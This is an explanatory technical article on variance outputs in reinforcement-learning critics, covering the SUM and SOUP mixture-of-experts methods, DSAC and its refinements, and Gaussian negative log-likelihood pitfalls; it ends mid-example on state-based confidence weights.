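# Learned Q-variance heads in deep reinforcement learning critics as a measure of value uncertainty on unseen tasks

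## What does a critic estimate, and how can the estimate go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many of its methods use a neural network called the critic to estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run. A Q-variance head is a second output of that network, and it estimates how large the error in the first is likely to be. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Mixture-of-Experts by Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed it for agents that have to handle several tasks, including tasks absent from training. Their algorithm is called SUM. Whether the second output can be used to predict failure on an unfamiliar task depends on what the critic estimates and on the different ways the estimate can be wrong.

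### Returns and Q-values

At each step, the agent observes a state *s* (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action *a* (a torque on each joint), and receives a reward *r* and a new state *s′* from the environment. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics determine the next state, and the reward scheme determines the reward.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and a robot receives rewards of 2, 3 and 4 before stopping, its return from the first step is 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.94. Its return from the second step is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so the return from the first step can also be calculated as 2 + 0.9 × 6.6 = 7.94. The return now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next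 step. The Bellman equation states this relation for average returns, and nearly everything a critic does depends on it.

The Q-value, written Q(*s*,*a*), is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness in the environment or the policy. A Q-value therefore depends on the policy, the dynamics and the reward scheme, and changing any of them can change the correct value for the same *s* and *a*.

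### How DDPG trains a critic

SUM builds on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) for tasks like controlling a robot. Researchers were still modifying DDPG a decade later, as in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025). An agent with only a few possible actions can compute a Q-value for each and take the action with the highest value. A robot's joint torques vary continuously, so an agent can't list every action. Even with only three torque settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

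DDPG avoids this by using two networks. The actor, μ(*s*), takes in a state and outputs a single action. The critic takes in a state and an action and outputs an estimate of Q(*s*,*a*). To train the actor, the algorithm calculates which small change to the action would raise the critic's output, then adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in that direction. Errors in the critic can therefore cause errors in the actor's behaviour.

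The critic needs something to learn from as well. The true return becomes known only after a long run, so DDPG uses a stand-in, the TD target (TD for temporal difference):

*y* = *r* + γ Q′(*s′*, μ′(*s′*))

This is the Bellman relation with an estimate in place of the unknown future value. Training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between *y* and Q(*s*,*a*). Only *r* comes from the environment. The rest of the target is a network's own output, and it usually makes up most of the target with the γ of 0.99 that Lillicrap and colleagues used. At that γ, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

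A replay buffer and target networks keep the procedure stable. The buffer stores up to a million past transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), and the critic trains on small random batches from it because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. The target networks, marked by primes in the formula, are slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor. If the critic supplied its own targets directly, every update would also change those targets, and training could diverge. DDPG instead moves the copies' weights a thousandth of the way towards the current ones after each update. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks went very poorly in many of their environments.

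They also compared the critic's Q-values after training with the returns that the agents collected in test episodes. The two agreed well on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. The estimates were worse on harder tasks, yet the agents often still performed competently. This is possible because the actor mainly needs the critic to rank nearby actions correctly, and a critic can do that even when its Q-values are inaccurate. A large error in a Q-value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent will fail the task.

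### Four sources of error

Some of the difference between a Q-value and the actual return is due to chance. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world with a cliff, where the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. A safe path always returns 4. A path along the ledge returns 4.8 on average, but wind there knocks the agent off with a probability of 5%. A critic that outputs 4.8 for the ledge path is exactly right, but the returns of individual runs will still be above or below 4.8. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, and more runs don't reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can. For example, an agent with a wind gauge among its inputs could predict some of the falls.

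Too little data is a separate problem. If the wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off the ledge, the agent has a 36% chance of not falling in 20 trials. If it hasn't fallen, its critic has no data to distinguish this wind from no wind, and will overestimate the ledge's value. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove, and a few thousand trials would be enough here.

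The two labels are less clear-cut in practice than in this example. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use each label for several distinct mathematical quantities. It also objects to the common assumption that a model's noise estimate stays steady far from the training data while only the epistemic part grows. That objection seems right, because a network's noise estimate for an unfamiliar input is itself a prediction and can be as wrong as any other.

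A critic can also be wrong because its target is wrong. In the example of the robot that earns 2, 3 and 4, if the target network values the second step at 5 when the true figure is 6.6, the target for the first step is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. A critic that outputs 6.5 matches its target perfectly but misses the true return by 1.44, and the training loss for that step does not reveal the error. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) concludes that uncertainty about a value learned from TD targets has to include uncertainty about the targets, as well as whether the network trained on that state at all. Such a value can remain uncertain even when the agent has a perfect model of its environment, because the uncertainty depends on the data the value network trained on. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) use "value uncertainty" only for epistemic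 uncertainty that includes these later steps, and "myopic uncertainty" for uncertainty about the present input alone.

Errors in the target may not cancel out, either. The actor is trained to choose the actions that the critic rates highest, and those are disproportionately the ones it overrates. The inflated values then enter the next round of targets. *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Pan, Cai and Huang) describes this overestimation in DDPG and notes that TD3, a successor designed to reduce it, can greatly underestimate values.

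The last source of error is a change of task. A critic that learned the value of running on open ground will still output an estimate when the robot faces a wall. That estimate may have been accurate and based on ample data for the original task, so collecting more data from that task will not correct the error.

### Calibration, ensembles and heads

A measure of uncertainty is useful to the extent that it matches the actual errors, which is called calibration. Suppose a critic outputs a Q-value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 for each of a thousand state-action pairs. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 680 of the targets should lie between 45 and 55. The critic is overconfident if only 400 do, and too cautious if 950 do. The result applies only to the cases tested, so a critic can be well calibrated on its training tasks and poorly calibrated on a new one. It can also be well calibrated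 against its TD targets even when those targets differ from the true returns.

One established way to detect missing data is to train an ensemble, a set of critics that do the same job but start from different random weights, and see whether they agree. Where data are plentiful, the critics all fit much the same targets, and their outputs might be 7.8, 7.9 and 8.1. If no data constrained them, their outputs still depend on the starting weights and might be 2, 9 and 14. The variance across the critics' outputs is called the ensemble variance. Zanger and colleagues report that it correlates well with true estimation errors, though each extra network adds computation and memory.

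A multi-head network needs far fewer parameters than a set of separate critics. A shared body of layers processes the input and feeds several small output branches, the heads, which each start from their own random weights. *Self-Adaptive Double Bootstrapped DDPG* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) presents SOUP, the predecessor of SUM. SOUP gives both the actor and the critic several heads, and uses random masks so that different heads learn from different transitions. Heads that share a body are less independent than separate critics because they can also share its mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

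### Three meanings of "unseen task"

Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a thermostat to distinguish two ways a task can be new. An agent has learned to hold a house at 22°C. If the owner sets it to 18°C in the same house, only the reward changes. If someone installs it in an office block and keeps the setting at 22°C, only the dynamics change, because the building heats and cools differently. Both can change at once, as when a driverless car drives to a new destination on an unfamiliar road surface.

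These cases are very different for a critic. In the office block, temperatures may move in ways that the network never met in training, and a measure of uncertainty can at least react to the unfamiliar inputs. With the new setting in the old house, every state can be familiar. Unless the setting is among its inputs, the critic receives the same *s* and *a* as before and outputs the same Q-value, which is now wrong. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy often needs some indication of the goal where rewards vary. A critic can also be given information about the task. A universal Q-function, Q(*s*,*a*,*z*), takes a code *z* for the task or policy as a third input.

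Research has covered the three cases unevenly. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing agents on situations they had not trained on. Rewards vary in 20 of them and dynamics in 19, usually along with other factors. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Later work has isolated the dynamics more often. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) changes physical properties such as gravity or friction and keeps the reward function fixed. SUM's unseen tasks are simulated running robots with altered body parts, which change the dynamics, and a course with a wall and a different reward, which changes both, but none of them changes the reward alone.

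### The proposal of 2019

Zheng and colleagues argued that a Q-value alone, from a critic trained on one task, is not a reliable basis for judging actions in a different or unseen task. SOUP had already tried to weight its critic heads by trustworthiness, using a confidence score from a separate network that received only the state. SUM drops that network and adds one output unit to each critic head, so that each head produces both a Q-value Q(*s*,*a*) and a Q-variance σ²(*s*,*a*) for every state and action. A single loss trains both outputs together, treating each TD target as a draw from a normal distribution.

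SUM pairs each critic head with an actor head to form an expert. When several experts propose actions for the same state, the variances help train the gating network, which learns to choose the expert that acts. Two proposals might each have a Q-value of 50, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 400. An ordinary critic would rate them as equal, but a critic that also outputs variance would give a typical error of 2 for the first estimate and 20 for the second.

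## How does a critic learn to predict the variance of its own Q-value?

A critic has to learn the variance of its Q-value from its own errors, because the replay buffer provides rewards and next states for computing TD targets but no correct variances. Suppose the critic's Q-values are usually about 2 away from the target while a robot runs on flat ground, and about 20 away while it climbs over a wall. A suitable loss function will push the critic's second output, the variance, towards the squared error, which is about 4 on flat ground and 400 at the wall.

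Zheng and colleagues took their loss from Nix and Weigend, whose *Estimating the mean and variance of the target probability distribution* (1994) proposed that a neural network could output a variance along with its prediction. This is a form of heteroscedastic regression, which is regression where the amount of noise varies with the input.

In SUM, the Q-variance unit receives the same features of the state and action as the Q-value unit. Because a variance must be positive and a raw network output can be any number, programmers usually pass the output through a function such as softplus, log(1 + eˣ), or have the network output the logarithm of σ.

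### From the normal distribution to the loss

If a TD target *y* is a draw from a normal distribution with mean Q(*s*,*a*) and variance σ²(*s*,*a*), its density is

*p*(*y*) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp(−(*y* − Q)² / (2σ²))

Good values of Q and σ² are those that give the observed targets a high density. Taking the logarithm turns a product over many targets into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, which is what gradient descent looks for:

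−log *p*(*y*) = ½ log(2π) + ½ log σ² + (*y* − Q)² / (2σ²)

The term ½ log(2π) is the same whatever the network outputs, so it can go. The rest is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which SUM averages over each batch of transitions:

*L* = ½ log σ² + (*y* − Q)² / (2σ²)

With σ² fixed at 1, the loss reduces to half the squared error, and the critic would learn the same Q-values as with DDPG's loss. When the critic also learns σ², both terms are needed to prevent it from lowering the loss without learning anything. Without the logarithm, it could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance for every input. It could also keep lowering the loss by shrinking the variance towards zero, however bad its Q-values were, if there were no squared-error term.

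For example, suppose the same state and action produce targets of 8 and 12 equally often, and the critic outputs Q = 10. The squared error is 4 each time, and the average loss depends on σ² as follows.

| σ² | ½ log σ² | (*y* − Q)² / (2σ²) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.386 | 0.125 | 1.51 |

The best variance here is 4, the mean squared error; 1 is overconfident and 16 is too cautious. In general, if *m* is the mean squared error for some input, the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²) − *m*/(2σ⁴), which is zero only when σ² = *m*.

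The mean squared error can also include bias in the Q-value. If the critic outputs Q = 7 for the same two targets, the errors are 1 and 5, and the mean squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. Of this, 4 comes from the spread of the targets around their average of 10, and the other 9 is the squared bias, (10 − 7)². The best σ² is now 13, which doesn't distinguish chance from a bad fit. The loss still favours the correct mean. With the best variance in each case, it is 1.19 at Q = 10 and 1.78 at Q = 7. But training may take a very long time to move Q from 7 to 10.

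### How a large variance preserves a bad fit

Gradient descent moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient. For a single target the two gradients are

∂*L*/∂Q = (Q − *y*) / σ²

∂*L*/∂σ² = (σ² − (*y* − Q)²) / (2σ⁴)

The gradient for the variance σ² raises it when the squared error is larger than σ² and lowers it when the squared error is smaller. The gradient for Q is the ordinary error divided by σ². This division makes sense if the variance comes from noise, because a noisy target is weak evidence and should move the estimate less. If the variance comes from a bad fit, the division slows the correction of the Q-values that are most wrong.

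Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how severe this can be even on an easy problem. They trained networks to fit a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a squared-error loss, a network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, part of the curve was still badly wrong after 10 million updates. Changing the optimiser, settings or architecture generally did not fix this, although larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better.

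Early in training, the network fits little more than a straight line through the wave, and the predicted variance σ² grows to match the errors. Then the network begins to fit one stretch of the wave. The variance there shrinks, which makes the gradients larger, so training concentrates on that stretch even more. The rest of the wave keeps its large variance and small gradients. By the end, a point in the badly fitted region has about as much influence as if it were sampled at one hundredth of the uniform rate.

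As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues propose β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), where β is between 0 and 1. Gradient calculations treat this multiplier as a constant, so the network cannot reduce the loss by changing it. The gradient for Q becomes (Q − *y*) / σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, β = 1 gives Q the same gradient as squared error, and β = 0.5 divides the error by σ instead of σ².

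Take two Q-values whose variances already match their errors: one is off by 1 and has a variance of 1, and the other is off by 10 and has a variance of 100. The sizes of their gradients are:

| Loss | Q-value off by 1 | Q-value off by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss (β = 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 1, or half the squared error | 1 | 10 |

Squared error gives the worse estimate ten times the gradient of the better one, and the original loss gives it a tenth.

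On 12 standard regression datasets, the original loss was statistically tied for the most accurate predictions on 5, β-NLL with β = 0.5 on 7, and plain squared error on all 12. β-NLL therefore recovered only some of the lost accuracy on these datasets. It did better at predicting the motion of a sliding object, where the typical error was 0.0192 with the original loss, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. The researchers found that the points the original loss had neglected in this task were the most important to model, because they captured physical interactions. For a running robot, the equivalent might be the moments when it hits a wall or begins to fall.

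Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5 but do not think one setting suits every problem. Ignoring the hard points can help if they are outliers from a noisy region, but a critic's designer usually doesn't know in advance which states are noisy and which are merely difficult.

### Protecting the mean completely

Even with β = 1, the variance output can affect the mean, because the two outputs share most of their layers and gradients from σ² still change them. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a model with a variance output "faithful" if its mean predictions are no worse than those of the same network trained without one.

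The method trains the mean with plain squared error and stops the variance gradient from reaching any shared layer, so that this gradient adjusts only the variance head. At every training step, the mean and the shared layers then provably receive exactly the same updates as in a network with no variance output, provided that both use the same random seed. Applied to DDPG, the method should produce the same Q-values as DDPG without a variance head, as long as nothing else in the algorithm uses the variance.

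The drawback is that the variance head has to work with features that the network learned for another purpose. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem in which one input determines the mean and the other determines only the amount of noise. Predicting the mean doesn't require the noise input, so a network trained on the mean alone may discard that information by its last layer, and a variance head attached there could not recover it. A critic could lose a sensor reading in the same way if the reading affected the spread of returns but not their average. SUM's loss avoids this particular risk because its variance gradients help train the shared layers, but for the same reason it can't guarantee the accuracy of its Q-values.

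### Networks that can fit every target

A large enough network can fit every training target exactly, including the noise. As the squared errors approach zero, so does the best σ², and the term ½ log σ² goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no lower bound. At a mean squared error of 0.0001, the lowest possible loss is already about −4.1. The model then predicts tiny variances for all its training data, which are no use for estimating its errors on new data.

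Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) also describe an opposite failure in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. Even a slight penalty on the mean network's weights can make it output the same value for every input, while the variance output accounts for all the remaining differences as noise. They mapped when each failure occurs by varying the overall strength of the penalties and how they were divided between the mean and the variance. Where the penalties were weak, a sharp boundary separated the two failures, so a small change in a setting could turn one into the other. They also found a region in which both outputs adapted to the data without overfitting. Their analysis, which uses mathematics from statistical physics, reduces the search for that region from two settings to one.

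A DDPG critic is probably somewhat protected from σ² collapsing to zero. Its buffer keeps receiving new transitions and its targets keep changing, so it never has a fixed set of targets to memorise. But many robot simulators are deterministic, and so is DDPG's target actor. The same state and action then give the same target until the target networks change, which leaves little noise to keep σ² from shrinking.

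A more direct solution is to estimate the variance from data that the mean was not trained on, because the errors on such data do not shrink to zero when the network memorises its training set. Jordahn and colleagues credit Nix and Weigend with making this argument for small networks in 1994. In their own experiments, many existing methods performed well if the mean was trained until it converged and the variances were then rescaled on a held-out dataset. Without that rescaling, the variances shrank to nearly zero.

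They then removed variance prediction from the main training run altogether. Their method trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes it, and fits small linear variance heads on held-out data. These heads take input from the network's hidden layers as well as its last layer, since an earlier layer may hold information that the last one has lost. The best-performing version fits a separate head to each layer and averages the resulting distributions.

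They tested it on QM9, a collection of small molecules with calculated properties. For a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, the new method had an average error of 5.64 and a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 (lower is better for both). Training both outputs together with the original loss gave 5.89 and −2.93, and the faithful method gave 5.62 and −2.32. On polarisability, however, the new method did worse than β-NLL, with a negative log-likelihood of −1.04 against −1.40 and an average error of 0.077 against 0.043, so training a variance alongside the mean doesn't always harm the mean.

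Jordahn and colleagues (2026) generally did not see the optimisation failure that Seitzer and colleagues (2022) had found with the sine wave. The two findings are compatible if the failure depends on network size and training length. Larger networks did better in the 2022 experiments, which suggests that size matters, and the 2026 experiments used large networks trained until the mean converged.

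It is less clear how much of this carries over to critics, because all four studies trained on fixed targets, whereas a critic's targets change as it learns. Fitting the variance after training could work for a finished critic if some transitions had been held out. It wouldn't work for SUM as designed, because SUM uses the variances during training to help choose between its experts.

### DSAC: the same loss in a working agent

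Despite these problems, critics trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood have often produced better agents. Zheng and colleagues compared SUM with DDPG using one head each, so that the loss was the main difference. SUM learned faster and did slightly better with both a hopping and a walking robot. The most developed work on such critics comes from a separate family of algorithms that began with *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2020).

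Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC) builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a successor to DDPG that adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions varied. DSAC's critic outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over returns. Its loss has the same form as SUM's but uses different targets. Apart from the bonus, the DSAC target is *r* + γ*Z*, where *Z* is sampled from the distribution that the target network outputs for the next step.

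Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the target network outputs a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 for the next step. SUM's target is always 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. DSAC samples its targets, which also average 100 but have a standard deviation of 9.9. DSAC's σ can therefore accumulate randomness from later steps, while SUM's σ covers only the mismatch with a one-step target.

Duan and colleagues regard dividing the gradient by σ² as an advantage because it makes the critic respond less to inflated targets where the variance is large, which limits overestimation. Seitzer and colleagues blame the same effect for bad fits. Duan and colleagues calculate that a single update adds the usual overestimation divided by σ². The calculation covers only one update, and a lower learning rate would shrink the added error in the same way. Small steps also slow the correction of wrong Q-values,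 so the case for DSAC depends mainly on its experiments.

The clearest comparison is between DSAC and a version of SAC with a single ordinary critic, which differs only in how it learns values. Averaged over five training runs on a simulated humanoid, this SAC overestimated Q-values by 15.9% and had a return of 8,525, while DSAC overestimated them by 5.3% and had a return of 10,824. On a two-legged walker, again averaged over five runs, SAC's overestimate was 944% and its return 2,176, compared with 18% and 6,920 for DSAC. These results show that the loss can improve Q-values and behaviour, but they don't test whether σ is accurate. DSAC's actor maximises only the mean, so σ affects it only through the critic's training.

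### Exploding gradients

DSAC's critic outputs σ instead of σ², and the gradient of the loss with respect to σ is

∂*L*/∂σ = −((*y* − Q)² − σ²) / σ³

The error is squared here, so unusual targets have a very large effect. With σ = 1, an error of 10 gives a gradient of size 99, and an error of 100 gives one of 9,999. A small σ is also dangerous, because with σ = 0.1 an error of just 1 gives a gradient of size 990. A very large σ makes the gradients vanish, so learning almost stops.

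DSAC includes two safeguards. It keeps σ at 1 or above, which also prevents the division by σ² from enlarging the steps for the mean. When it updates σ, it clips the target to within *b* of Q. With *b* = 20, an error of 100 counts as 20, and the gradient falls from 9,999 to 399. In tests on a four-legged robot, a minimum σ of 1 gave the best results, and clipping generally improved performance, though the results depended somewhat on *b*. If *b* is too small, the critic learns the wrong variance, and if it is too large, the clipping has little effect.

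Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* that the original DSAC was still sometimes unstable. In their new comparison, it scored 9,074 on the humanoid, below the 9,335 of standard SAC, which uses two critics. In the 2020 comparison, DSAC had scored 10,824 and standard SAC 9,019. On a one-legged hopping robot, the original DSAC overestimated Q-values by an average of 2,172.

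The first refinement in DSAC-T, an improved version of DSAC, removes unnecessary randomness from training the mean. In the earlier example, where DSAC's targets varied around 100, DSAC-T trains Q towards 100 and uses the random draws only to train σ. It also trains two critics and builds the targets from whichever has the lower mean, which further limits overestimation.

The remaining refinement adjusts the scale of the gradients. DSAC-T sets the clipping distance *b* to three times the average σ, so that it adapts as returns grow or shrink. It also multiplies the whole gradient by ω, the average of σ² over recent batches. If every reward became 100 times larger, the errors would grow by a factor of 100 and σ² by a factor of 10,000, so the original gradient for the mean would become 100 times smaller. Multiplying by ω makes it 100 times larger, as with squared error. In tests on a two-legged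 running robot, DSAC-T performed about equally well at every reward scale, while a version without this adjustment learned poorly when the rewards were multiplied by 0.1 or 0.01.

The multiplier ω doesn't stop the critic from neglecting bad fits, however, because it is the same for every transition in a batch and leaves their relative weights unchanged. For the two Q-values with variances of 1 and 100, the average variance is 50.5, so the gradients of 1 and 0.1 become 50.5 and 5.05, and the worse estimate still has a tenth of the influence. β-NLL does change the relative weights, because it multiplies each point's loss by a power of that point's own variance.

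DSAC-T achieved the highest or joint highest return on 11 of 12 tasks, including 10,829 on the humanoid. The exception was a swimming robot, on which it scored 138 and plain DDPG scored 146. Its average Q-value error on the hopping robot was −7, compared with 2,172 for the original. But it was less accurate than SAC on the two-legged running robot, where its average error was 24 and SAC's was −5. Performance on the humanoid fell when Duan and colleagues removed either the steadier mean target or the second critic, so the variance output alone doesn't explain DSAC-T's results.

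### What FastDSAC kept and removed

*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this critic for simulated humanoids with 61 controls across the body and hands. It collects experience from many simulations at once and trains on batches of 32,768 transitions. It keeps DSAC-T's two critics, the steadier target for the mean and the multiplier ω, but removes the clipping of targets, which the researchers found prevented the critic from learning the true variance.

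DSAC-T also adds a small constant to the denominators of its gradients so that they can't explode when σ approaches zero. FastDSAC reduces this constant from 0.1 to 0.000001. With the larger constant, a variance of 0.001 becomes 0.101 in the denominator of the mean's gradient, so the critic hardly distinguishes between states with small and very small variances.

Xue and colleagues say that large batches make these changes safe. An outlier with a gradient of 9,999 adds about 39 to the average gradient in a batch of 256, but only 0.3 in a batch of 32,768. The safeguards would still be useful for an agent that trains on small batches. SUM used batches of 1,024, and its published loss has neither clipping nor a minimum variance.

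FastDSAC's final returns were 1.8 times those of FastTD3 on a basketball task and 3.5 times on a difficult balancing task. FastTD3 is a leading algorithm with a deterministic actor. The critic isn't the only reason for these gains, because FastDSAC also has a new kind of actor, which directs random exploration towards the joints that matter least for the task.

Xue and colleagues isolated the critic better in a second experiment, where they gave the new actor to an agent with a C51 critic, which represents the distribution of returns as probabilities on a fixed grid of values. FastDSAC outperformed this agent on all nine tasks tested, with about twice the return on the balancing task. The C51 critic's performance on the basketball task depended heavily on the range of returns its grid covered. A Gaussian critic needs no such range, since its mean and variance can adjust as the returns change.

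## Why is a confidence score computed from the state alone not enough?

SOUP's confidence module is a network that gives each critic a weight based only on the state. These weights raised returns on both tasks in SOUP's experiments, but a critic gets the same weight for every action in a state, even if it is right about one action and wrong about another.

### How SOUP chooses an action

SOUP grew out of an entry to a competition in which simulated human skeletons had to run past obstacles. In their part of *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), Zheng, Yuan and Lin gave DDPG several actor heads and several critic heads. Every critic scored every actor's proposal, and the skeleton executed the action with the highest total. SOUP keeps this procedure and adds the weights. With K heads of each kind, a single step works like this:

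1. Each actor head receives the state *s* and proposes an action, μₖ(*s*).
2. Each critic head outputs a Q-value for each of the K proposals, which makes a table of K × K numbers.
3. The confidence module receives *s* and outputs one weight *c* per critic, greater than 0 and at most 1.
4. For each proposal, SOUP multiplies every critic's Q-value by that critic's weight and adds up the results.
5. The robot executes the proposal with the highest total, plus some random noise for exploration.

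SOUP picks the proposal *k* that maximises Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*s*) Qᵢ(*s*, μₖ(*s*)). With five heads there are 25 Q-values but only five weights, so each critic's weight applies to all five of its Q-values.

SOUP trains only one randomly chosen actor-critic pair per episode, so some critics are worse than others at any given time. Zheng and colleagues found that returns sometimes oscillated early in training when all critics counted equally. They attributed the oscillation to critics that had trained too little or settled on a poor solution, and added the module to reduce their influence.

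### Training the weights on the immediate reward

Nobody can tell the module what the correct weights are, so SOUP trains it by policy gradient, a method that makes choices more likely when high rewards follow them. The update is

θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(*s*,*a*) · Q(*s*,*a*)

Here θ stands for the module's parameters, α for the learning rate and π(*s*,*a*) for the probability of choosing action *a*. The larger the Q-value, the more the update favours the choice. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how the weights determine π(*s*,*a*), even though SOUP always takes the proposal with the highest total.

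The true Q-value is unknown, so their experiments use the immediate reward *r* instead. They call it an unbiased sample of the Q-value, meaning it is right on average, and cite REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. But REINFORCE uses the actual return, as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues explain in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The immediate reward is only the first term of that return.

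The missing part, the reward from later steps, is usually most of the return. If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, its discounted return with SOUP's γ of 0.99 is about 100, so the immediate reward is about 1% of the return.

There may have been practical reasons for the shortcut. The replay buffer stores single transitions, not complete runs, and training the module on the critics' Q-values would be somewhat circular because the module is supposed to correct those critics.

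A shortfall that was the same for every action would do no harm. Sutton and colleagues show that adding a function of the state alone to the values leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The shortcut causes trouble when later rewards depend on the action, for example when some actions lead to a fall.

One of SOUP's two test tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the robot by default receives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A fall ends the run. SOUP used v1, which, like other versions before v5, gave the reward of 1 even on the step when the robot fell.

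Suppose one proposal is a lunge at 3 metres per second that ends in a fall, and another is a steady hop at 2 metres per second that the robot can repeat. Ignoring the penalty, the reward is 4 for the lunge and 3 for the hop, so the module's feedback is better for the lunge. But the return is 4 for the lunge and about 300 for a full run of hops.

Zheng and colleagues say a critic's confidence rises after positive rewards and falls after negative ones. But on Hopper, the torque penalty is at most 0.003 per step, so the reward is negative only if the robot moves backwards at about 1 metre per second or faster. Most bad choices would still earn a positive reward. The immediate reward is still a reasonable guide on this task as long as the robot stays upright, because a fast hop usually brings a high reward both immediately and later.

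### What the weights achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested SOUP on Hopper and on Walker2D, its two-legged counterpart. Using five heads, they compared four ways to set the weights:

- **No confidence:** every critic has a weight of 1.
- **Fixed confidence:** the critic paired with the actor that made the proposal gets 0.5, and the other four get 0.125 each.
- **Decayed confidence:** a critic's weight starts at 1 and shrinks gradually to 1/K, which is 0.2 here.
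- **Self-adaptive confidence:** the module sets the weights.

The module gave the highest returns, and its training fluctuated less than that of the other strategies, especially in the early and middle phases. But those strategies were weak competitors because none of them uses evidence about how accurate a critic is. Decayed confidence may not differ from using no confidence at all, because if all the weights shrink together, every total shrinks by the same factor and the robot chooses the same actions.

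The returns below are averages over 10,000 training episodes, with standard deviations.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, one head | 1,217 ± 762 | 1,611 ± 683 |
| Five heads, no module | 1,656 ± 418 | 2,286 ± 428 |
| Five heads with module | 1,758 ± 349 | 2,795 ± 403 |
| Ten heads, no module | 1,982 ± 269 | 2,835 ± 367 |
| Ten heads with module | 2,154 ± 236 | 3,218 ± 315 |

With five heads, the module raised the average return by 6% on Hopper and 22% on Walker2D. With ten heads, it also raised the average and reduced the spread. So the score helped on single tasks, the only setting SOUP was built for.

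The extra heads contributed more than the module did. On Hopper, going from one head to five added 439 points, and the module added another 102. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many training runs they averaged, so it's hard to tell how much of that 102 could be due to chance.

These averages also cover all of training, so they reflect how fast the robot learned as well as how well it finally performed. The best return on Walker2D with five heads rose by only 2%, from 6,072 to 6,186, which suggests that most of the 22% came from faster or steadier learning. But the module didn't always speed up learning. With ten heads on Hopper, the robot first reached a return of 2,000 after 1,155 episodes without the module and 1,366 with it.

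The experiments also didn't compare the weights with the critics' actual errors. Higher returns are consistent with the weights tracking accuracy, but they don't prove that the weights do.

### One weight for all of a critic's Q-values

A year later, in the SUM paper, Zheng and colleagues criticised their own "rough state-based confidence strategy". The module receives neither the actors' actions nor the critics' internal features. They argued that this limits its accuracy, especially when tasks differ in complexity and reward scheme.

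A module that takes only the state as input can give each critic only one weight in that state, even if it could predict every action the actors will propose. SOUP's actors are deterministic, so the state determines their proposals and the module could in principle learn to predict them, but it would have to keep relearning them as the actors changed.

The following invented case has two critics and two proposed actions:

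| | Action *a*₁ | Action *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Critic 2 | 2 | 5 |
| True Q-value | 10 | 5 |

Critic 1 is right about *a*₁ but badly overrates *a*₂. Critic 2 is right about *a*₂ but underrates *a*₁. The better action is *a*₁.

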